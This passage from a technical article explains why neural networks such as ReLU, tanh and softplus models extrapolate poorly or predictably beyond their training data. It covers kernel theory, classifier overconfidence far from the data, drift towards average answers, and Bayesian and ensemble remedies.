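- Networks of softplus units, log(1 + e^z), a smooth relative of ReLU, continued in straight lines.

Inside the training region, the three averages were very similar. Outside it, they separated as their activation functions would suggest, even though the hidden layer was untrained. Hsieh also extended each fitted curve in a straight line from the outermost example, using the curve's slope at that point. In all three cases, this line was closer to the true curve than the network's own tail. The softplus tail also becomes straight eventually, but not necessarily with the slope it had at the edge.

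### Ten years of settlement from two years of data

A building sinks gradually as its weight squeezes water out of the soil beneath it, and engineers may have to predict this settlement years beyond their measurements. In a preprint, Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, tested networks on a standard curve for the process, in which the settlement after t years is

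S(t) = 100·(1 − e^(−t/2)) mm

It reaches 63.2 mm after two years and 99.3 mm after ten, slowly approaching 100 mm. Kumar trained three networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, on 20 observations from the first two years and extended their predictions to year 10. *MLP Extrapolation Failure*, a course notebook with the same experiment, trains each network for 3,000 passes through the data. All errors below are root-mean-square.

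| Activation function | Training error | Output at year 10 | Error, years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2–3 mm | about 290 mm | 104 mm |
| Tanh | 2–3 mm | 60–61 mm | 32 mm |
| Sigmoid | 2–3 mm | 60–61 mm | 32 mm |
| True curve | | 99.3 mm | |

The ReLU network predicted almost three times the correct settlement. A straight line from the true value at year 2 to 290 mm at year 10 rises by 28 mm a year. Its error over those eight years would be 103 mm, almost the same as the network's 104 mm, so the network's prediction was probably a straight line from about year 2 onwards.

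Its slope was also wrong from the beginning. The true curve rises by only 18.4 mm a year at year 2, and a line with that slope would reach about 210 mm at year 10. The remaining 80 mm comes from an excess slope of 10 mm a year, which is hard to see in the training data. Over the last half-year of observations, it adds only 5 mm, and a fit that is typically off by 2 or 3 mm can easily include an error of that size. The line 6x − 9 was based on the assumption that the network had the right slope at the edge of the training data, which was not true here.

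The tanh and sigmoid networks instead predicted too little settlement. Their output at year 10 was lower than the true settlement at year 2, so it had in effect stopped rising when the data ended. A foundation designed for 61 mm of settlement would settle another 38 mm.

This happened even though the true curve levels off, as does the output of a network of saturating units. The network's plateau was at the wrong height because the observations cover only the first 63% of the settlement. Xu and colleagues found the same limit in a simpler setting, where a tanh network could extrapolate the tanh function only when the training region was wide enough.

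The close agreement between the tanh and sigmoid networks is little reassurance, because the two are not independent. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, a sigmoid network can compute any function that a tanh network of the same size computes. Agreement among networks with the same activation function can also mislead. Rocha and colleagues fitted several ReLU networks to 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At unseen distances, the disagreement between the networks was only 9% of their error, because they all continued in straight lines in the same direction.

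The best activation function depends on the target. *Heavy Quarkonium Spectrum and Decay Constants from a Neural-Network-Based Holographic Model* (2026) uses a network to help calculate the masses of particles made of a heavy quark and its antiquark. With tanh, the predicted masses were within 0.5% of the measured ones. For the higher excited states, the predictions were more than 5% too large with ReLU and more than 8% too large with SiLU. The paper's explanation for ReLU is that the network can put a breakpoint at the second-to-last training point and run steeply from there to the last one, so a single example sets the slope of the whole tail. Something similar may have happened in the settlement case, although tanh did badly there.

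Extrapolation errors are less dramatic in measured data with many inputs. Hsieh used records of six environmental variables, including river flow, rainfall, wind speed and air pollution in Beijing, training on one part of each record and testing on another. The networks generally had smaller errors than linear regression on test inputs that resembled the training data, but this advantage largely disappeared on outlying inputs, where some networks made very large errors. For outlying inputs, Hsieh recommends replacing the network's prediction with a linear extrapolation or a warning that no reliable prediction is available.

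### No warning in the training error

All the parabola networks in the three-way comparison fitted their training region almost exactly, and the settlement networks were all within a few millimetres of their observations. The settlement networks' training errors were so similar that an engineer could not have used them to tell which network would predict 290 mm and which would predict 60 mm.

Reducing the training error further does not reliably help either. Rocha and colleagues tested this on sin(x² + y²), which oscillates faster with distance from the origin. They trained networks on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 and tested them at distances up to 4. Networks with a sine activation function, which suits this target, had training errors 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. At the new distances their errors were 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for ReLU. The true values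 lie between −1 and 1, so always answering zero would have given a lower error than any of these networks. The sine network with the lowest training error was among the worst at the new distances.

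## When a straight continuation is the right one

ReLU networks got the parabola and the settlement curve wrong because they continued in a straight line where the target bent. If the target is also straight beyond the data, the same continuation can be correct at any distance. Xu and colleagues worked out when this happens for networks with any number of inputs, and their theorems remain the main theory of how ReLU networks extrapolate.

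### What training does in a very wide network

The theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which Xu and colleagues call two-layer networks because they count the output layer. Training is idealised, with an infinitely wide hidden layer, random and suitably scaled starting weights, and gradient descent that minimises the squared error in infinitely small steps.

In such a network, each parameter changes only slightly during training, because slight changes to very many units add up to a large change in the output. The output therefore depends almost linearly on the changes in the parameters, although it still depends nonlinearly on the input x. The breakpoints stay close to where they started.

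We can therefore calculate the trained function without running gradient descent, using the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how strongly a small training step on an example at x′ changes the output at x. If we ignore the network's random output before training, the trained function is a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training inputs xᵢ, with weights that make the fit exact. Of the many functions that fit the examples exactly, this one requires the smallest change in the parameters, measured by the sum of the squared changes.

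Two examples of y = x, at −1 and 1, are enough to show the result. Suppose the units' constants have the same random spread as their input weights. Each unit then contributes 1 + xx′ to the kernel if it is on at both inputs, plus the product of its outputs at the two inputs, and K(x, x′) is the average over all units. This gives K(1, 1) = 2 and K(1, −1) = 0.318, and the trained function is

f(x) = (K(x, 1) − K(x, −1)) / (2 − 0.318)

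| x | f(x) | Average slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 6.43 | 0.598 |
| 100 | 59.95 | 0.595 |

The network fits both examples of a straight line. Beyond x = 2 its function is almost straight, but the slope settles at 0.595 instead of 1.

### How quickly the prediction straightens

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues describes the same behaviour for any training set. At a distance t from the origin in a direction v, the change in the prediction over a further distance h approaches β·h as t grows, where the slope β depends on the training data and on v. The difference between the actual slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

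The proof relies on a count of the units that can still bend the prediction. Along a given direction, a unit bends the prediction only where it switches on or off, and the share of units that switch beyond distance t is proportional to an angle that shrinks like 1/t. With one input and the random starting values of the worked example, 3.2% of the breakpoints lie to the right of 10 and 0.32% to the right of 100.

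A finite-width ReLU network always becomes straight past its last breakpoint, but that breakpoint can lie anywhere. A network could follow a parabola closely up to x = 1,000 and only then become straight. Theorem 1 rules this out for the idealised network by bounding how much the slope can still change after a given distance. Rocha and colleagues point out that the theorem describes what gradient descent converges to, whereas the division into straight pieces is a property of the functions the architecture can represent.

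The bound contains a constant that depends on the data, so the theorem alone doesn't show whether the prediction straightens near the data or far away. Xu and colleagues measured this on ordinary networks with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training region and continuing outward for ten times its radius. They scored the fit with R², which is 1 when the predictions lie exactly on a straight line.

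The paper's main text describes R² as always above 0.99, but its appendix reports that more than 96% of the values are. Over the same stretch, a line fitted to x² would have an R² of about 0.96, and one fitted to √x about 0.98. The threshold therefore separates straight tails from these curves, though by a smaller margin than "0.99" might suggest. These networks were finite and many had more than one hidden layer, so the measurements are better evidence about practical networks than the theorem is.

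A network with straight tails can only match targets that are nearly straight along every direction from the origin. Quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots are not, and in the experiments the networks extrapolated them badly. Each training set had 20,000 noise-free examples with inputs no further from zero than 1, and the test inputs went up to 10. Even a curve as gentle as the square root can cause large errors. A straight line that continues √x from x = 1 with the correct slope of 0.5 reaches 5.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 3.16. By contrast, the networks extrapolated linear targets well across many training settings.

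### Limits of the theorem

The idealised conditions exclude much of what practical networks do. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) notes that networks of finite width are not equivalent to a fixed kernel, because their kernel changes during training and comes to depend on the data. The paper adds that leading networks clearly outperform the corresponding fixed kernels, which suggests that this change is useful. Theorem 1 does not cover how the change affects the tails.

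The origin is also a special point in the theorem, although its location is often arbitrary. Zero is a different temperature in Celsius and in kelvin, for example, and shifting all inputs by a constant changes the kernel's predictions. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proves, in the same idealised setting, that when the training data lie away from the origin, predictions for inputs approaching it are quadratic instead of linear. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns inputs very far from the origin.

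Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activity, are another exception. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* proves that a single such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded at any distance, for any training set. This prevents the ever-growing errors that a straight continuation can produce, and the paper reports benefits in practical tasks such as making predictions for proteins larger than those in the training data. But a bounded output cannot follow a linear target indefinitely, so normalisation removes the one kind of extrapolation that ReLU networks reliably get right.

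### Covering every direction

Even when the true function is linear, whether a network extrapolates correctly depends on where the training examples lie. Suppose the function is β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues shows that the idealised network matches it exactly at every input after training on only 2d examples, provided they lie in d mutually perpendicular directions and the d opposite directions. The researchers computed the kernel solution for 100 such training sets, and the test errors were zero up to rounding.

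The slope in the worked example at −1 and 1 came out as 0.595, even though the example seems to meet this condition, because its network includes the constants bᵢ. The proof of Lemma 1 uses units without them. Without constants, a one-input network is two straight rays that meet at zero, so the training point at 1 fixes the right-hand ray and the one at −1 fixes the left-hand ray. Constants let the network bend in other places, and two training points are then too few to determine its shape.

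Theorem 2 replaces the carefully chosen examples with random ones. It requires the training distribution to cover a connected region that has points in every direction from the origin, such as a cube or sphere around it. Under this condition, the network's prediction converges to the linear target at every input as the number of examples grows.

Ordinary linear regression needs much less, because d examples in independent directions determine a linear function. A ReLU network needs more because it can also represent functions whose slopes differ on opposite sides of the origin. Take the target x₁ + x₂, and suppose that x₂ is zero or positive in every training example. The network

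ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + k·ReLU(−x₂)

fits all of them exactly for every value of k, because its last unit is always off. At the input (3, −2) the correct answer is 1 and the network returns 3 + 2k, which is correct only if k = −1. Linear regression on the same examples would find the right answer. If x₂ were instead fixed at 0.1 in every example, linear regression would fail too, since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 0.1 would give the same labels.

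In the simplest case, a network has one input and no constants. No unit is then on at both a positive and a negative input, so the kernel between two such inputs is zero. Such a network, if trained only on positive inputs, therefore returns 0 at every negative input, whatever the training labels were.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of missing directions in the training data, using linear targets with 1, 2 or 32 inputs and 10,000 training examples. In some runs they fixed the first input at 0.1 during training. In others they restricted some or all of the inputs to only positive or only negative values. The test inputs ranged over both signs and extended well beyond the training values. Errors stayed small when the training data covered every direction but were often much larger when directions were missing.

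The same reasoning may explain part of the harm from spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not in general. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, a camel against a green background is a missing direction. This is an analogy, since image recognition is not a linear target.

### Corners inside and outside the data

A target can have corners and still suit a ReLU network. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so two units reproduce it exactly, and it is straight in both directions away from zero. Rocha and colleagues use it to separate two conditions for successful extrapolation:

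- Representability means that the architecture can compute the target exactly. For a ReLU network, the target has to consist of finitely many straight pieces that join up.
- Observability means that the training data determine which of the functions the architecture can compute is the right one. For a ReLU network, they take this to require that every corner of the target lies inside the training region, with part of each outer piece visible.

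If the training examples for |x| run from −3 to 3, the target meets both conditions. If they run only from 1 to 3, they leave out the corner at x = 0, so the function f(x) = x fits them perfectly but returns −2 at x = −2, where the correct answer is 2.

Their other example is a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A network with about a hundred hidden units can represent it exactly, but if the network is trained on only three of the teeth, its data contain no information about the corners of the other forty-seven. Its output is straight outside the training data, so it will not continue the pattern, however obvious the pattern looks in a plot.

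The same researchers fitted x² with networks of twelve hidden units, increasing the number of training examples from 5 to 150. The number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the breakpoints were better placed.

Rocha and colleagues state that a ReLU network recovers |x| with essentially no error if the corner is in the data, but they do not report training one. Xu and colleagues trained networks on |x| and on |x₁| + |x₂|, with the corners inside the training region, and only some training settings gave the correct continuation. Meeting both conditions is therefore not enough, because training also has to find the right function.

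Observability also guarantees less than its definition suggests. Even when the data shows every corner of the target, the network can have additional breakpoints, as in the earlier example with a breakpoint at 2.5. By Theorem 1, large bends far from the data are unlikely in very wide networks, but ordinary training can leave small ones near the edge of the data.

### Building the curve into the network

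When a target is not straight, we can build its curved part into the network so that the network has only straight parts to learn. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why graph neural networks sometimes extrapolate well. These networks take a graph as input, such as a road map with towns as nodes and roads as edges. In each round, a small ordinary network processes every node together with each of its neighbours, and the graph network combines the results for each node, usually by adding them.

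The task of finding shortest paths shows why the method of combination matters. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating one step:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)

If the graph network combines results by taking their minimum, the small network inside it only has to learn addition, which is linear. If the graph network adds the results instead, the small network has to approximate the minimum, and that approximation will fail outside the training range.

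The researchers trained networks on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and lengths up to 10. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated better than networks that used sums, but the choice made less difference within the training range. The same held for a built-in maximum when the task was to find the largest number of neighbours of any node. For that task, the researchers also proved that the idealised network learns the right function if the training graphs are varied enough. Training on cycles, in which every node has exactly two neighbours, gave larger errors.

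A change to the input can serve the same purpose, as the sine and cosine features do in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of stars and gave it the gravitational term for each pair of stars, which depends on mass and the inverse square of distance. This added no information, but it left the network only linear steps to learn, and predictions improved for unseen masses and distances.

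A third option is to change the units. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units, φ(z) = z², extrapolated quadratic targets well. A four-layer version did not, because squaring repeatedly produces polynomials of higher degree. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply their internal signals together, reports a theorem that such networks can extrapolate to some nonlinear functions in the same idealised setting. As with feature maps, someone has to choose a nonlinearity that suits the task.

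### Is the true structure necessary?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much wider conclusion from cases like these. They argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that produced the data. They mean that the model's parts, and the ways it combines them, correspond to those of the mechanism, so the two agree on every valid input. A fitted approximation does not qualify, however accurate it is on the training data.

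Much of the evidence fits this view. ReLU networks succeeded on linear targets and sometimes on |x|, but failed on curved targets. In the researchers' experiment on 1/r², one network received the exact distance r as input. Its error was 0.049 on inputs like those in training and 0.046 at unseen angles, which do not affect r. At unseen distances, where the network still had to extrapolate the curve, its error rose to 4.88, compared with 2.42 for an ordinary network.

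They also tried a program that searches through formulas on sin(x² + y²), a target on which their sine networks had failed. The program recovered the exact formula from the training examples, and its error on the distant points they tested was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. But they had supplied sine as one of the building blocks. When they removed it, the program returned a wrong formula that fitted the training data noticeably worse.

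The thesis is weaker as an explanation of why networks fail. Rocha and colleagues claim that networks succeed once they can represent the target, and conclude that networks fail because they cannot represent it. The mixed results on |x| contradict this, since the same architecture could represent the target in every run and its success depended on the training settings.

Whether equivalence is necessary depends on what counts as generalising. If generalising means exact agreement at any distance, equivalence is necessary almost by definition, because a model that always agrees with the mechanism computes the same function. If a small error over a useful range is enough, the forecasting model TimesFM is a counterexample, since it continued a sine fairly well without being given its formula. Rocha and colleagues allow an exception for targets that level off, where a sigmoid network can stay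 close to the truth because its output also flattens.

They acknowledge that their thesis is not a theorem and list results that would refute it. One is a fitted approximation that exactly matches a curved mechanism, even on test inputs chosen to expose a mismatch. Hardly any approximation could meet that standard, so the absence of one is weak support for the thesis. Another result, more practical to test for, is that errors on such a mechanism outside the data keep falling without leveling off as researchers add data or parameters.

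## Classifiers far from their training data

The networks so far have returned a single number, which a straight tail made too large or too small. A classifier instead returns a probability for each class, so its outputs stay between 0 and 1. Straight tails can still push one of these probabilities towards 1 in places with no training examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in nearly every ReLU classifier. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the opposite in image and text models, whose outputs often moved towards a cautious average on unfamiliar inputs. The two findings are compatible, mainly because they concern different kinds of distance from the data.

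### From scores to confidence

A classifier with K classes first computes K scores, f₁ to f_K. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

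With two classes, the probability of the first is p₁ = σ(f₁ − f₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, so it depends only on the difference between the scores f₁ and f₂. Suppose a ReLU network has one input t, its training examples end at t = 5, and its scores past the last breakpoint are 0.3t and 0.1t. Its confidence in the first class is then σ(0.2t). This is 0.73 at t = 5, which may be accurate if the classes overlap. It rises to 0.88 at t = 10 and is above 0.9999 at t = 50, although there are no training examples at either point.

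Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident classifiers, divides all scores by a constant. This only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. If the constant is 5, the network has the same confidence at t = 250 that it had at t = 50 before scaling.

### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues extends this example to any number of inputs, classes and layers. In the theorem, an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, so it moves along a ray from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and every score is linear within each region. A ray cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it eventually stays in one region. From there on, each score is a linear function of α. The class whose score has the largest slope eventually leads the others by an ever-growing margin, and its probability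 approaches 1.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The activation functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does. The network may also contain convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across an image, and several other common components.
- No two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region. Otherwise the difference between them could stay constant, and so could the confidence.
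- The direction of x is not one of the rare directions in which the two leading scores rise equally fast.
- The input can grow without limit.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition on slopes very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. But a narrow network with one input can violate it if all its input weights are positive, because every unit is then off for very negative inputs and all scores are constant there.

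The theorem doesn't give the distance from the training data at which a network becomes nearly certain. To measure this, the researchers multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

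Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. Each class's score in such a network is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to a training example. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also prove what distance is enough to keep the probabilities within a chosen margin of 1/K. For example, suppose there are two classes, γ = 1, and the absolute differences between the two classes' weights add up to 10. Both probabilities are then within 0.01 of one half at any input more than 2.5 away from every training example.

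### Noise within the range of valid images

Pixel values are bounded, so a valid image cannot move along a ray indefinitely and the theorem does not directly apply. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested their networks on unfamiliar images with normal pixel values. They compared ordinary training with a fix called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises confident predictions on them. Before applying the penalty, ACET searches for an altered version of each noise image that gives high confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

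The table gives the average confidence for two training sets. "Searched noise" is noise altered to raise the confidence, using a similar but longer search.

| Test images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, ACET | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.1% | 98.6% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Searched noise | 100.0% | 16.2% | 100.0% | 11.2% |
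| Related images (letters; photographs in other classes) | 82.1% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Less related images (clothing; house numbers) | 65.4% | 23.9% | 80.0% | 26.3% |

ACET lowered confidence on ordinary noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. It had little effect on accuracy. Test error rose from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST and fell from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10. A simpler version without the search also reached 10% on ordinary noise, but its confidence on noise found by the search was still 98.5% for CIFAR-10. Neither version helped much with images that resembled the training data, such as letters for a network trained on digits.

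The theorem still applies after ACET training, because the result is still a ReLU network. On MNIST, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which is so large that the overconfidence hardly matters in practice. But it rose only from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and it stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

### Drift towards the average answer

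Even without ACET, the networks in the table were less confident on noise than on familiar images. Kang and colleagues studied this pattern more broadly. They hypothesised that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs approach what they called the optimal constant solution. This is the answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to give the same answer for every input. For cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each class in the training labels, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% each. For squared error, it is the average label.

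They tested it on eight datasets, two of which share a row here:

| Training data | Unfamiliar test inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kind of photographs with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and paintings |
| BREEDS Living-17 and Non-living-26 (two datasets) | New subclasses of the same classes |
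| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin lesion images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits, labelled with age | Blurred portraits |

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple model to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. Their score is the average probability the model assigned, across the test inputs, to the input being from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

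One of these loss functions requires the network to predict a standard deviation along with each value. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predicted standard deviation grew as the researchers rotated the images or added noise. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have produced part of the drift. The researchers also acknowledge that their score measures how distinguishable two sets are, not how difficult the new one is. A test set drawn from one narrow part of the training data would score high even if the network handled it well.

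### Small features and constant terms

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how each layer processes its input. A layer multiplies the incoming activity by weights and adds constants called bias terms. The weights respond strongly to activity in a few directions, and training inputs mostly produce activity in those directions. Activity from unfamiliar inputs lies partly outside them, so the product is smaller, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The constants, which are the same for every input, then dominate the output.

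For example, suppose a network's last layer receives two activities, u₁ and u₂, and the difference between its two class scores is 3u₁ + 0.1. A familiar input with activities (2, 0) gives a difference of 6.1 and a confidence of 0.998. An unfamiliar input with activities (0, 2) produces just as much activity, but u₂ does not affect the difference, which is therefore only 0.1 and gives a confidence of 0.52.

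The researchers confirmed several parts of this account on trained networks. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller products in the later layers, and their activity lay less in the directions to which the weights respond. When they set the activity at a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the optimal constant. In a simplified theoretical setting, they derived the final constant from the labels of the examples nearest the class boundary. If those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, the constant approximates the average answer.

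Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already described a similar filtering effect. A deep classifier keeps the features that separate its training classes and discards most others, so unfamiliar images tend to produce weak or unusual activity in the last layer. Weak activity lowers confidence, just as dividing the scores by a constant would. On standard image tests, they found that confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of 75% to 99%, where random guessing scores 50%. Methods designed for this purpose typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. In their experiments, the remaining errors came less from extrapolation than from unfamiliar images that produced the same last-layer activity as familiar ones.

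The drift has exceptions, and Kang and colleagues titled a workshop version of their work *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. On MNIST, adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the network, produced larger activity than ordinary digits and moved the outputs away from the constant. When the researchers added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to portraits, the network predicted higher ages, further from the average. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

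### Two meanings of "far"

Hein and colleagues move away from the data by scaling up an input, while Kang and colleagues use different kinds of input with ordinary pixel values. Pearce and colleagues point out this difference between the theorem and their own image tests. The same network can therefore show both behaviours. In the two-activity example, an unfamiliar input with activities (0.2, 1.99) gives a score difference of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.67. Multiplying the activities by 100 raises the difference to 60.1 and the confidence to almost 1.

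The theory of Kang and colleagues is compatible with this because it assumes inputs of length at most 1. Its basic version also covers only networks without bias terms, and in a ReLU network of that kind, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every score by 100. Their measurements are also compatible with those of Hein and colleagues, since both studies found lower confidence on many unfamiliar images and found that a deliberate search could raise it again.

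The number of inputs also matters. An image has thousands of inputs, so it can change in many directions that have little or no effect on the network's units. With a single input x, there is no other direction to move in, and far from the data a ReLU unit that is on only becomes more active as x grows in size. Small ReLU classifiers are therefore better described as certain far from their data. The drift towards an average answer happens mainly in large networks with many inputs.

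Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings partly through normalisation layers. But Kang and colleagues found similar trends in otherwise identical networks trained with and without such layers, so the drift does not depend on them. Normalisation makes more difference along a ray. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activities and divides by their standard deviation. Far out, all the activities grow in proportion, and the division cancels the growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* compared ReLU networks with one input on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The outputs continued in straight lines without normalisation but soon levelled off with a single normalisation layer.

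The same paper proves that this stability depends on training, because some normalised networks have other weights that fit the training data equally well but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The paper's guarantee concerns squared error, and a bounded output can still be far from the average label.

As Rocha and colleagues add, softmax outputs cannot diverge, but they can settle at certainty as easily as at the average answer. In a small classifier with sigmoid hidden units, the scores level off and the confidence stays below 1. The level it reaches depends on the heights of those plateaus, which the data constrain only weakly, as the parabola experiments showed.

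### Disagreement between networks

If one network's confidence is unreliable far from the data, several networks might do better. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starts, and users often treat disagreement among them as a warning. Rocha and colleagues tested this with six networks on their sin(x² + y²) task, where the training points extend to a distance of 2.2 and the new points to 4. This is a regression task, so softmax plays no part in the result.

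The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π. For example, a point at distance 3 has the same correct value as one at distance 1.65, which is inside the training range. In this way, 56.3% of the distant test points repeat a value from the training range. The other 43.7% fall on a part of the wave that the training data do not cover.

The ensemble had an error of 4.43 on the repeated points and 4.21 on the others, although the true values lie between −1 and 1. The disagreement between its members was only about a quarter of their error in both groups, so it would have badly underestimated the error.

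The researchers also tried a detector that flags any input far from its nearest training example, and it flagged both groups. They count the flags on the repeated points as false alarms, because the formula-search program described earlier had recovered the exact function and answered those points correctly. That holds for someone using the program, but the ensemble was wrong about the repeated points, so the flags were right for anyone relying on its answers. The detector can't show which answers follow from the data once the formula is known. The repeated points were on average farther from the training data than the others, at 1.16 compared with 0.82, so using closeness to identify those answers would favour the wrong group.

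The networks' disagreement was a better guide to their error when the structure of the task was built in. In the experiment on 1/r², networks given the exact distance r disagreed by more than their error at unseen angles, where only r mattered. At unseen distances, they again disagreed too little.

### Treating the weights as uncertain

A different approach keeps one network but replaces its fixed weights with a probability distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that for two classes it can be enough to do this in the last layer. They use the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss, and computing it requires no retraining. Averaging the predictions over this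 distribution gives approximately

confidence = σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the average difference between the two scores and v is its variance.

In the first example of this section, the difference was 0.2t. Suppose the slope of 0.2 is now only an average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then m = 0.2t and v = 0.04t². Far out, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to t, so their ratio approaches a constant:

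| t | Fixed weights | Variance 0.04t² | Variance 0.04t³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 50 | above 0.9999 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

With the variance of 0.04t², the confidence levels off at 0.83 but does not fall. With a smaller standard deviation of 0.1, it would level off at 0.96. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) is a follow-up by the same researchers, who acknowledge that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data. They add an infinite set of ReLU features whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, as in the last column, so the confidence falls towards one half. The features can be added to networks that are already trained, and they don't affect predictions near the data.

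The last-layer method did well in two-class experiments. On noise images multiplied by 100, ordinary networks averaged 98.8% to 100% confidence, while the Bayesian versions averaged 50.6% to 67.5%. But the method also lowered confidence on familiar images, from 99.9% to 79.4% for a pair of MNIST digits. That is probably too low, since networks classify such digits almost without error.

The theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues covers only two-class problems, and their results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced a CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. An MNIST network's confidence remained at 99.9% with the same method, but fell to 55.6% with a version that had uncertain weights in every layer. Kristiadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all their Bayesian methods performed well far from the data. Ulmer and Cinà (2020)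 argue in *Know Your Limits* that uncertainty estimates for ReLU classifiers do not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs.

The method also needs information from outside the training data. Someone has to choose how wide the distribution of weights should be before the data narrow it, and held-out examples similar to the training data cannot show which width suits distant inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also use noise images, choosing a width that gives low confidence on them and high confidence on familiar images.

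### Making the average answer a cautious one

Kang and colleagues use the drift to make a network more cautious. In their task, a correct classification earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. On unfamiliar inputs, a network trained to predict these rewards therefore drifts towards predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward. An ordinary classifier drifts towards the class frequencies and has no output for abstaining.

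On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the test images became less familiar. It earned about as much reward as an ordinary classifier on familiar images, and its advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The method works only if the drift occurs, which is unlikely in a small ReLU network with one input. Far from the training data, that network's predicted rewards would continue in straight lines. If the line for some class rose faster than the line for abstaining, the network would choose that class at every input beyond some point.

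## Adding hidden units to a noisy curve

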